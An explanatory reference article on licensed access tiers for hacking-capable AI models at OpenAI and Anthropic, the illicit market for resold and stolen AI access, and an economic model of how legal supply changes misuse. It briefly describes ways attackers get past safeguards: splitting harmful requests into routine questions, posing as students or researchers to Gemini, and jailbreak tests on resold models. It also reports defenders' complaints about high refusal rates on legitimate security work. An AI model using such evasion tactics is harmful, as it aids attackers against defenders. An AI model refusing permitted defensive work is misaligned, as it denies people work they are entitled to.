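# Licensed access to dangerous AI capabilities and its effect on illicit use

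## What licensed access to dangerous AI capabilities is

Licensed access to a dangerous AI capability means that a developer supplies the capability to customers it has approved and withholds it from everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell hacking ability this way. Security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work get a model that will help them break into systems they have permission to test. An ordinary subscriber who makes the same request usually gets a refusal. Such a level of service is a *licensed access tier*. The developer grants the licence, although the US government now helps review applicants for Anthropic's strictest tier.

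Under licensed access, a company sells a dangerous AI capability to approved customers, which could either reduce or increase illicit use. A legal supply may take business away from people who resell accounts or offer models with the safeguards removed. But it also gives many more people a more permissive product, and some of them may pass it on.

### Why developers do not simply refuse

Attackers and defenders of computer systems do much of the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might be a programmer who plans to patch the code or an attacker who has obtained it. A capability that serves both is *dual-use*, and a filter that reads only the request has to treat them alike.

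Wybitul (2025) argued in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that any refusal rule based on content alone will block legitimate users, let adversaries through, or do some of both, depending on how strict it is. Adversaries can also split a harmful request into routine technical questions, each of which a developer would be unwise to refuse. Letting users explain their purpose in the prompt doesn't help much, because adversaries can lie.

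Strict safeguards also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models as developers tried to balance access against misuse.

The idea of controlling the user as well as the request is older than these programmes. Shevlane (2022) named and developed it in *Structured Access*, which defines the term as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system that stops the user from doing harm with the system and from modifying or copying it to escape the controls. Shevlane started from the idea that a model is both information, stored in a file that anyone can copy, and a tool. If a developer hands over the file, it can't choose which uses come with it, because the recipient knows either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything.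 Keeping the file on its own servers lets the developer offer the tool for some uses and not others.

Some controls are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse. Others are procedural, such as vetting customers and turning some away. Shevlane pointed to laboratories that print DNA to order and must screen customers' orders. The developer can also withdraw a capability or a customer's access later. None of these measures works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight.

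Wybitul's proposal specifies the procedure in more detail. The developer defines categories of risky output, such as advanced virology or advanced cybersecurity, and trains classifiers to recognise them. When an answer falls into a category, the system checks whether the user holds the matching credential, such as a confirmed affiliation with a research institution. If so, it gives the answer and logs the exchange; otherwise, it refuses and explains which verification the user needs. It still refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone. The proposal describes a design and reports no experiment. It also leaves open how verification should work, which is much of the difficulty.

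The companies still mostly write their own rules. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators or an independent standards body administer the tiers instead.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the model OpenAI's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal scale of dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2026). In the pilot, users could verify their identity so that safeguards would interrupt their security work less often. Teams that wanted an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

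OpenAI widened the scheme within ten weeks. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

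On 10 August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's ordinary models have two layers of protection, a screening system that can block requests about hacking and the refusals the models learned in training. Blue removed the screening but kept the trained refusals. Red gave access to a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse far less.

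The difference in practice is very large. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reported how often each model would respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
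| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this class of work, then, Blue access adds almost nothing, and the main difference is between Blue and Red. This doesn't make Blue useless, because OpenAI built the test from the hardest dual-use requests, while Blue is meant for tasks such as examining malware or checking that a patch works. The test also measures whether a model complies with requests, not how well it carries them out. On skill, the August results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits, but the general model with Blue access did better on the standard version of a harder exploitation test. Much of what Red customers got in August was a model that refuses fewer requests.

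By November, licensed users were also getting a more capable model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites company statements that it outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the highest level on its scale, and offered it first to selected Daybreak Red customers.

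Astra itself also carries the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and develop new attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, with stronger safeguards. Ordinary customers, not only licensed ones, therefore use a model that has the dangerous capability, and the safeguards are meant to keep them from using that capability.

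### Anthropic's narrower start

Anthropic began with far fewer customers. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. (Counts of the first cohort vary: Anthropic later spoke of roughly 50 partners, and press reports of about 40.)

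Anthropic restricted access to the model because it did not yet know how to block the most dangerous outputs reliably, and because it wanted defenders to have a head start before other developers caught up. It kept to this reasoning in June, when it added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that it would affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for general release.

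OpenAI justified the breadth of its programme on grounds of fairness as much as security. It wanted objective criteria, automated where possible, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate for a central body to choose who may defend themselves. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) lends this concern some support, describing access to models as a new competitive advantage that AI companies hand out in the security industry. But OpenAI also chooses who gets access, through applications rather than invitations.

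In August Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 behind a code-scanning product and began working with security firms to build it into their own tools, so that more defenders could benefit without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less to misuse.

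Direct access followed on 6 October, when the company reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. The program had previously offered a single level of access to weaker models. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest tier.

### The rules in December 2026

The table lists the conditions in force at the start of December, taken from OpenAI's help page on Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

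| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals in defensive work, on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | Case-by-case approval; for individuals, identity verification, a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development; GPT-5.6-Cyber; fewer refusals on the newest general models | Separate approval, stronger verification, access controls |
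| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations | OpenAI's strongest cyber model | A further approval for this model; use from approved network addresses |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Identity or business verification; multi-factor login |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of genuine testing work; background checks; organisation-controlled devices |
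| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government; managed devices |

The two companies' access rules have become more similar. Both admit individuals only to the lowest tier and reserve exploit development for organisations. Anthropic, once the stricter of the two on safeguards for individuals, is now the more permissive. Its Defense Access gives independent researchers relaxed safeguards on Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, whereas Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

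OpenAI states that a commercial agreement does not guarantee access, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants keep access to the general models and may reapply after seven days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page of October, an earlier version of the programme's rules, listed possible reasons for rejecting an organisation, including doubts about its identity, the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

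Anthropic's tiers loosen only the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place, although Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page also lists the model's ability in biology research as a reason for restricting access.

### Illicit access, malicious use and the attacker who cannot apply

"Illicit use" can mean illicit access or malicious use, and licensing may affect the two differently. *Illicit access* is use of a model or capability by someone whom the supplier or the law has not permitted to use it, whatever their purpose. A bug hunter who borrows a colleague's approved account to finish honest work has illicit access. *Malicious use* is use intended to cause harm, with or without a licence, and it includes an approved tester using the model to rob a client.

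Three further terms describe what can happen once a legal supply opens. *Substitution* means that a user switches from an illicit supplier to a licensed one. *Expansion* means that total use grows because legal supply brings in people who would otherwise have used nothing. The companies may want expansion, since most of the newcomers should be defenders, but it also increases the number of accounts that someone could steal or lend. *Diversion* means that a licensed capability reaches someone without a licence, through sale, theft, sharing or misuse by an insider. OpenAI's ban on resale and Anthropic's caps on user numbers both guard against diversion.

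Much of the evidence on substitution comes from other goods, especially cannabis, and how far it applies to AI depends on a difference in who can become a legal user. After legalisation, someone who used to buy cannabis from a dealer can buy the same thing for the same purpose from a licensed shop, but no access tier makes an attacker a legitimate user. OpenAI permits licensed users to test only systems that they own or have explicit authority to test, and Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent in every tier. An attacker who passes verification has deceived the supplier and remains ineligible.

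Suppose that 1,000 people use a hacking model illicitly, of whom 900 are honest professionals and 100 are attackers. If 800 of the professionals switch to a licensed tier, the number of illicit users falls by 80 per cent, but all 100 attackers remain, and their share of illicit users rises from a tenth to half.

Licensing can still affect those 100 attackers, but only indirectly. Sellers who lose most of their honest customers may raise their prices or close. Investigators may find the attackers more easily among fewer buyers, and licensed defenders may fix the flaws that the attackers were counting on. Licensing can also help an attacker who buys a diverted account that is better than anything the illicit market offered before.

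## Who obtains AI access illicitly, and why

Some people buy AI access from illicit sellers because they want a lower price or live where the developer doesn't sell. Others want to stay anonymous, need a model that won't refuse their legitimate work, or intend to do harm. The licensed tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic address only the refusals, so the number of illicit users a licence could win over depends on how common each motive is. The evidence on that is patchy, because most of it concerns cheap access to ordinary models and little concerns hazardous capabilities.

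The motives also overlap. People may avoid the official seller because of price, regional blocks, a wish for anonymity or the model's refusals. Intent to harm is a purpose for using the AI, and an attacker with that purpose may also be short of money or live in a blocked country.

### Resold and stolen access

Much of the trade runs through relays. The customer pays a reseller and points their software at the reseller's server, which forwards each request to the developer under the reseller's account and sends back the answer. The developer therefore doesn't know who the customer is.

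The largest relay market appears to be Chinese. Anthropic doesn't sell to users in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are majority-owned by firms based there. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes "transfer stations" that resell access there, usually at 10 to 30 per cent of the official price. Their customers include students, professors, hobbyists, software companies and smaller resellers. Operators keep prices low by pooling free trial credits, reselling unused quota and splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several users. Some also use accounts bought with stolen cards, though Qian found the share hard to verify. The logs of prompts and answers may also be valuable as training data for other models. Several Chinese developers have said the logs are the real source of profit, but Qian could not confirm that operators systematically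 sell them.

English-language resellers look smaller. Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, examined one called Poison Claude, which charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token (the unit of text by which developers bill). A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. The Hacker News reported nearly 970 users for a second service. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and considers them a fraction of those on offer, so these counts don't show the size of the whole market. The bigger transfer stations handle far more traffic. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says they can generate tens of millions of requests a day.

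Stolen accounts can be cheaper still. Researchers at Google Threat Intelligence Group found underground markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent (LB.ua, *FT*, 2026, relaying a Financial Times interview with the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist). Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the developer blocks the first one. The owner of the stolen account pays for the usage. In an operation called Jet Night, hackers sold unlimited use for $60, while one victim received a bill for almost $1 million (Antipov, *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, 2026).

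Thieves have plenty of stolen account access to sell. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a single batch of data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The batch contained thousands of working login tokens for technology and AI services.

### What a rise in prices can show

Google reported in September 2026 that the average price of AI credentials on underground markets had more than doubled during the year (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Buyers mainly wanted Claude, Gemini and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin.

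A price can rise because demand grew or because supply shrank. If demand grew, the quantity sold should rise too, and if supply shrank, the quantity should fall. The press accounts give no sales figures from Google, but Google did report that both would-be buyers and sellers had multiplied on the forums it watches, according to the Japanese news site ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. The increase in sellers makes a shrinking supply less likely, so the simplest explanation is that demand grew faster than supply.

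That reading could still be wrong. More sellers might have fewer working logins in total if developers were closing accounts faster or checking identities more strictly. The average price can also double without any single item becoming more expensive, if sales shift from basic chatbot subscriptions to pricier coding agents. And a login is worth more when the model it gives access to improves.

The licensed tiers opened in the same year, but the price rise is not evidence that they drew customers away from illicit sellers, because losing customers would have reduced demand and lowered prices. At most, some customers left and newcomers more than replaced them. The tiers may not have affected this market at all, since these credentials mostly unlock ordinary accounts.

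Even if illicit prices doubled, they would still be far below official ones. A login that had sold for 3 per cent of the official price would then sell for 6 per cent. A legal supplier that wants these customers will have to offer something other than a lower price.

### What the buyers receive

Quality is one candidate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resale services from CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They identified 17 services whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by authors in places such as China where the official service is restricted. They then tested three popular services in depth, comparing 24 of their model offerings with the official versions. (Qian's article gives the impression that the team tested all 17.)

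The worst result came on a benchmark of medical exam questions, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The team also ran a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to a fixed set of questions, and in all three cases the result matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers, rather than swapping in a cheaper model, used the real one with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money.

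The evidence of swapping is better for other models. Eleven of the 24 offerings failed the fingerprint test. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official price for it. In trials on models of known identity, the test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the genuine ones. At that rate, testing 24 offerings would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

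More recent relays have similar problems. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The team flagged seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the ten that charged official prices or more, because their answers to knowledge questions differed from the official model's. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy in their sample. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. At one of them, the team could confirm from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens.

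Wu and colleagues excluded relays that demanded cryptocurrency, required large deposits, or had no English site, so their sample probably overrepresents the more respectable relays. Some relays in the sample may not be breaking any rules.

Customers take other risks. The reseller can read every prompt, and the developer may cut off the account behind the service in the middle of a job. Four of the 17 services on the CISPA list had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues published.

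Unlike a relay, a legal supplier can guarantee which model answers and keep the service running, and it has no middleman reading the traffic. That may be worth the full price to a company whose product depends on the answers, but it will matter less to a hobbyist who is saving 90 per cent. Better quality also attracts only customers who notice when it is missing, and a relay's customers see little more than a model name and a price. GLM-4-9B, sold as GPT-5, lost between 2 and 8 percentage points on a competition mathematics test, a drop that few buyers would detect in ordinary use.

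### Criminal chatbots

Sellers of the "uncensored" chatbots advertised on criminal forums promise answers that well-known models refuse to give, whereas relay operators sell discounted access to those models. The uncensored chatbots are therefore the part of the illicit market that most directly resembles a licensed tier.

Illicit AI services are often poor. In December 2026 the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported on one in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*. Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University had examined a chatbot sold as WormGPT and found that it ran Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The sellers had advertised viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection, but the researchers found this claim to be false. The service had more than 4,000 registered accounts, of which about 200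 paid.

Those figures cover only one of the services that have used the name WormGPT. The creator of the original closed it in August 2023, and imitators have used its name since, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) by the security company Rapid7. Rapid7 concluded that most criminal chatbots are repackaged public models or thin layers over commercial ones, that many are short-lived, and that some are scams. A few do remove the restrictions as promised. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) revealed that Xanthorox, which its seller presented as an independent model, relied on commercial ones.

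By January 2026, the security company Group-IB had counted at least three sellers of AI models for illegal work, with more than 1,000 customers. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that standard subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month and premium ones $200 to $350. At the standard rate, 200 subscribers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month, comparable to the revenue of a small business.

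Skulkin identified the main customers as novice attackers who can't get past a model's safeguards themselves or run a model on their own hardware. Some of them may not know that comparable models are free to download, and few will go to the police when the product works poorly.

Daybreak Red would serve an honest penetration tester with the same needs far better than these chatbots, provided their employer qualifies. But neither Vedomosti nor Rapid7 describes such a customer, and the novices who do buy are ineligible for a licence. Where buyers mean harm, the chatbots' poor quality protects the public, and a better supplier would put the public at greater risk.

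Sales of criminal chatbots are also a poor measure of how many criminals use AI. Rapid7 found that criminals at the cheap end of the market often still default to free tools and stolen accounts on mainstream services. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes more skilled criminals running modified models on their own machines. These criminals never appear on a seller's customer list.

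### Which of these buyers a licence could win over

Price is probably the most common motive. Unit 42 writes that many users of transfer stations are developers looking for inexpensive access. A licence would not help them, because they would have to apply for it and still pay for a plan. A discount would help more, and Zhang and colleagues recommend academic pricing and sponsored access for researchers. Kirk suggests that some customers may not realise they are breaking the developer's terms, because the resellers' websites look professional. Those customers need to be told that they are breaking the terms, and a licensed tier would make no difference to them.

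Buyers in blocked regions are a harder case for licensing. A developer could in principle vet and license a hospital's security team in a country where it doesn't otherwise sell, but Anthropic's regional rules exclude such customers whatever their purpose. It is also hard to tell how much the wish to get around a regional block matters by itself. Someone in Shanghai who uses a transfer station gets access and a 90 per cent discount in the same purchase, and nobody knows how many such buyers would pay full price if Anthropic opened sales there. Wu and colleagues' sample provides limited evidence, since half of its relays charged official prices or more. Their customers must value something besides a low price, such as payment options, many models in one place or access from a blocked region.

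A licence cannot offer anonymity, because whoever grants it must find out who the customer is. Okta lists anonymity among the attractions of the grey market. Resellers can hide a customer's network address from the developer, and many ask for no personal details and accept cryptocurrency. Their customers get less privacy than they may think, because the reseller can read what they send. Some people want anonymity for innocent reasons, and they will avoid a licensed tier, as will those who are hiding from the police.

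The last group is honest users whose work a model refuses, the people the tiers were built for. Their demand is the hardest to find in the market data. Okta, Qian and Unit 42 all discuss why people buy, but none mentions it. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists cheap tokens, regional blocks and the collection of data for distillation (training one model on another's answers). Axios reported that cyber defenders complain about refusals, but their complaints don't show that they went to illicit sellers.

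They might not, because a cut-price Claude account gives access to the same Claude, with the same refusals. Resold models don't reliably refuse less, either. When Zhang and colleagues tried known techniques for getting past safeguards, the resold models sometimes gave more harmful answers than the official ones and sometimes less harmful ones. In one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the harmfulness score fell from 0.90 on the official service to about 0.67 on the resold ones. A tester who keeps meeting refusals has more to gain from an open-weight model or a colleague's licensed account, and resale figures cover neither. The market that researchers have measured may therefore include few of the people a licence could win over.

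Attackers buy in this market. A criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other cybercriminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum posts offering brokered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which quickly attracted interest even though the sellers were new. Price matters to these buyers too, and Hultquist worries that cheap stolen access gives attackers an economic advantage over defenders, who pay in full. Attackers cannot get a licence, and neither can companies that buy access to copy a model, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, with one network managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Qian accepts that distillation may occur but thinks that those who make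 such accusations mistake a general market for a campaign by a few firms.

These sources don't give the share of buyers who intend harm, which is the most important number here. Unit 42 contrasts the developers with other uses that are "less benign" but gives a percentage for neither. Its evidence also comes largely from victims of theft, who know more about the charges they incurred than about who bought the access.

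Comparing sales of cheap and expensive relays can partly separate price from the other motives. Language, email domains and network addresses give some indication of region. Evidence of intent appears only in the prompts, which the reseller can read but the developer receives mixed together from many customers under shared accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), however, describes attackers who presented themselves to Google's Gemini as students or security researchers. A count based on stated purpose would therefore include some attackers among the honest users.

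## A model of how legal supply lowers or raises misuse

Licensing affects attackers mainly through diverted accounts and through prices on the illicit market, which may rise or fall once honest customers leave. Economists have studied much the same problem in the markets for drugs, ivory and cannabis, and a few of their ideas are enough for a rough calculation.

### How buyers respond to prices

The *own-price elasticity* of demand is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by about 5 per cent. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, put the typical estimate for illegal drugs at about −0.5, but they considered none of the estimates reliable because data on illegal sales are scarce. For cannabis, Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), in *Weeding out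 the dealers?*, cite estimates between −0.5 and −0.79.

Economists call demand *inelastic* when purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. If police pressure raises the price of a drug by 10 per cent and purchases fall by only 5 per cent, users spend about 5 per cent more in total. Becker and colleagues showed that tougher enforcement can therefore draw resources into the trade even while consumption falls. A developer that closes resellers' accounts might likewise leave the remaining resellers with more revenue.

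Demand for AI access probably falls as the price rises, because people buy access to use it rather than to show it off. Not all goods follow this pattern. Midgette and Gore (2026), in *How illegal wildlife trade adheres to and defies conventional market behavior*, point out that scarcity can make some wildlife products more desirable.

Becker and colleagues use a *full price* that includes inconvenience and the risk of punishment as well as the money a buyer spends. For someone buying AI access illicitly, this would include the hours spent finding a seller and the money lost to fraudulent ones.

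The *cross-price elasticity* measures how purchases of one good respond to the price of another. If cheaper legal cannabis reduces sales of illegal cannabis, the two are substitutes and the elasticity is positive. An honest penetration tester might treat a licensed tier and an illicit chatbot as substitutes. Attackers can't get a licence at any price, so a cheaper licence affects them only if it changes what illicit sellers charge or offer.

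### A worked example

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. *M* malicious and *B* benign people use the illicit market. A developer then opens a licensed tier. A share *s* of the benign users take licences, and *N* people who had used nothing before join them. A fraction *d* of all licences reach malicious users through diversion, one user per licence. The number of malicious users then changes by

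*d*(*sB* + *N*) − *eM* × *sB*/(*M* + *B*)

The first term is the number of malicious users who gain access through diverted licences, and the second is the number who give up because the illicit market has lost customers. The fraction *sB*/(*M* + *B*) is the share of customers the illicit market loses, and *e* is the percentage by which malicious use falls for each 1 per cent of customers lost.

Suppose the illicit market has 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign users, 60 per cent of the benign users switch to licences, 20,000 newcomers also take licences, and *e* is 0.3. The developer issues 25,400 licences, and the illicit market loses 5,400 of its 10,000 customers, or 54 per cent. Malicious use in that market falls by 0.3 × 54 = 16.2 per cent, or 162 people. If 0.5 per cent of licences leak, 127 malicious users gain access, and the total number of malicious users falls by 35. If 1 per cent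 leak, 254 gain access, and the total rises by 92.

With 1 per cent diversion, the number of malicious users rises by 9 per cent, to 1,092, even though the total number of illicit users falls from 10,000 to 4,692. The other 3,600 illicit users are benign. A developer that counted only illicit users would conclude that licensing had more than halved the problem. The *channelling rate*, the share of all users who go to licensed suppliers, would also look like a success, at about 84 per cent.

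Malicious use stays level when diversion is about 0.64 per cent, or one licence in 157. This break-even rate is *e* (0.3) multiplied by the malicious share of the illicit market (0.1) and by the share of licence holders who came from that market (5,400 out of 25,400, or about 0.21). If all licence holders had come from that market, the break-even rate would be 3 per cent.

Newcomers matter so much because they take no business away from illicit sellers, yet their licences can leak. At a diversion rate of 0.5 per cent, five newcomers cancel the benefit of one benign user who switches, and at 1 per cent two are enough. The example has 3.7 newcomers for every switcher, so legal supply lowers misuse at the lower rate and raises it at the higher one.

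The model counts malicious users, not the damage they do. It assumes each diverted licence adds a malicious user, but some would go to attackers who already use a poor chatbot and would now have a much better tool. Other stolen or borrowed licences would go to honest people and should not be counted in *d*. The model also leaves out attackers who obtain a licence by deception and attacks that licensed defenders prevent.

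### Why attackers may pay less

The value of 0.3 for *e* assumes that attackers suffer when honest customers leave. They may benefit instead, in which case *e* is negative.

The National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010) explains that when police arrest more street dealers, sellers have to pay their dealers more for the extra risk, so they need a higher price to supply the same amount. A licensed tier takes customers away from illicit sellers without changing their costs, so the illicit price tends to fall.

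How far the price falls depends on the sellers' costs. In the basic model of Becker and colleagues, every supplier has the same constant cost per unit and competition keeps the price at that cost, so losing customers would not change the price. They also consider suppliers with different costs. In that case, falling demand would push out the highest-cost suppliers first, and the price would fall to the level that covers the costs of those who remain.

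Illicit AI sellers probably include some who can cut their prices a lot and some who can't. A relay that pays for the tokens it forwards can't cut its price much. A thief with thousands of stolen logins has already done the work of stealing them, and would rather sell them cheaply than wait for the developer to close the accounts.

Sellers with little competition have more room to cut prices. Auriol and colleagues argue that prohibition keeps rivals out of the cannabis trade and lets dealers charge well above their costs, so dealers can cut prices in response to legal competition and still profit. In Québec, government shops first sold dried cannabis for 8 to 10 Canadian dollars a gram, close to the earlier black-market price. By mid-March 2019, the average black-market price in the province was below 6 dollars, according to a crowd-sourced price website.

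The share of people aged 15 and over in Québec who used cannabis rose from 14 per cent in 2018 to nearly 20 per cent in 2021. Auriol and colleagues attribute the increase to this pricing policy and the dealers' response. The figures alone don't show how much of the increase came from cheaper dealers and how much from other causes, such as the convenience of a legal shop. But the model predicts that some of the new users will buy from dealers, because the dealers' prices have fallen. Attackers are in a similar position to those users, but they have no legal shop to go to.

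Economic modelling of the ivory trade supports the same conclusion. In *The Complex Interaction of Markets For Endangered Species Products*, Fischer (2003) modelled what happens when governments allow limited legal sales of a banned product. Fischer explained the reasoning for general readers in Resources' *Can market incentives from limited, legalized trade in certain products help protect endangered species?* Suppose law-abiding customers buy only certified ivory, while the rest buy whichever is cheaper. If law-abiding demand is high, these customers buy the whole legal stock and the black market carries on as before, at the same price. If it is moderate, some black-market customers switch to legal ivory and the black-market price falls.

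A lower black-market price for ivory helps elephants because poachers earn less from each tusk. But in AI the harm comes from using the product, rather than from supplying it as in the ivory trade, so a lower price helps attackers.

Fischer's result depends on keeping the legal and illegal markets separate. Prices in Japan suggest that they were fairly separate for ivory. After the international ban, large legal tusks settled at about 60,000 yen per kilogram, while smuggled ivory cost 20,000 to 25,000. Fischer warned against reading too much into these figures, since tusks differ and five dealers dominated the legal trade. Where traders can pass off poached ivory as certified, law-abiding customers also bid up the price of poached ivory, and poaching may increase. Something similar happens in AI when an honest customer mistakes a professional-looking reseller for an authorised one.

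If *e* in the worked example is −0.1 instead of 0.3 and diversion stays at 0.5 per cent, the loss of 54 per cent of customers raises the number of malicious users by 5.4 per cent, or 54 people. Diverted licences add the same 127 as before, so the total rises by 181 instead of falling by 35. Stopping diversion would still leave an increase of 54.

A fall of about 11 per cent in the illicit price would be enough to produce this if attackers respond to prices as drug users seem to, with an elasticity of −0.5. The reported Québec price fell by at least a quarter. Attackers may not have the same elasticity as drug users, but an *e* of −0.1 isn't an extreme case.

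### Pricing illicit sellers out

A legal supplier could try to drive out the remaining illicit sellers by charging so little that none can compete. Auriol and colleagues call the highest legal price that achieves this the *eviction price*. Suppose buyers ignore the risk of arrest and value legal cannabis one and a half times as highly as a dealer's. If the dealer loses money on any sale below $60 an ounce, the dealer cannot keep customers at a profit when the legal price is under $90.

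The eviction price is higher when the legal product is better or when the authorities make illicit selling more costly. In a simulation based on the US market, with a 0.1 per cent chance of arrest and a $1,000 fine for buyers, Auriol and colleagues obtained these results:

| Policy | Eviction price per ounce | Rise in total cannabis use |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $98 | 53–91% |
| No enforcement against illegal sellers | $42 | 64–111% |
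| Buyers value the legal product twice as highly, relative to the illegal one, as in the baseline | $186 | 37–63% |

In all three cases the dealers disappear and total use rises substantially. The increase is smallest when the legal supplier relies most on quality to draw buyers away from dealers, because it can then charge more. Buyers of illegal drugs have reason to care about quality. *A Structural Model of the Retail Market for Illicit Drugs* (Galenianos and Gavazza, 2017) uses data on crack cocaine purchases to estimate that legalisation would raise average purity by about 20 per cent and cut its variation by about 80 per cent, because buyers could see how pure a drug was.

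Becker and colleagues were more optimistic about total use. They showed that a government could tax a legal drug so heavily that people would consume less of it than under prohibition, provided it also punished untaxed sellers enough to stop them undercutting the taxed price. But they assumed that legalisation wouldn't itself increase demand much, and accepted that the evidence on this was unclear. In the cannabis model, a legal buyer gets a better product and no longer risks arrest, so more people buy at any given price.

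Enforcement may also be harder than it sounds. *A Search-Theoretic Model of the Retail Market for Illicit Drugs* (Galenianos, Pacula and Persico, 2009 working paper; final version 2012) notes that after Britain imposed high duties on tobacco, the underground trade reached 20 per cent of all tobacco spending in the late 1990s.

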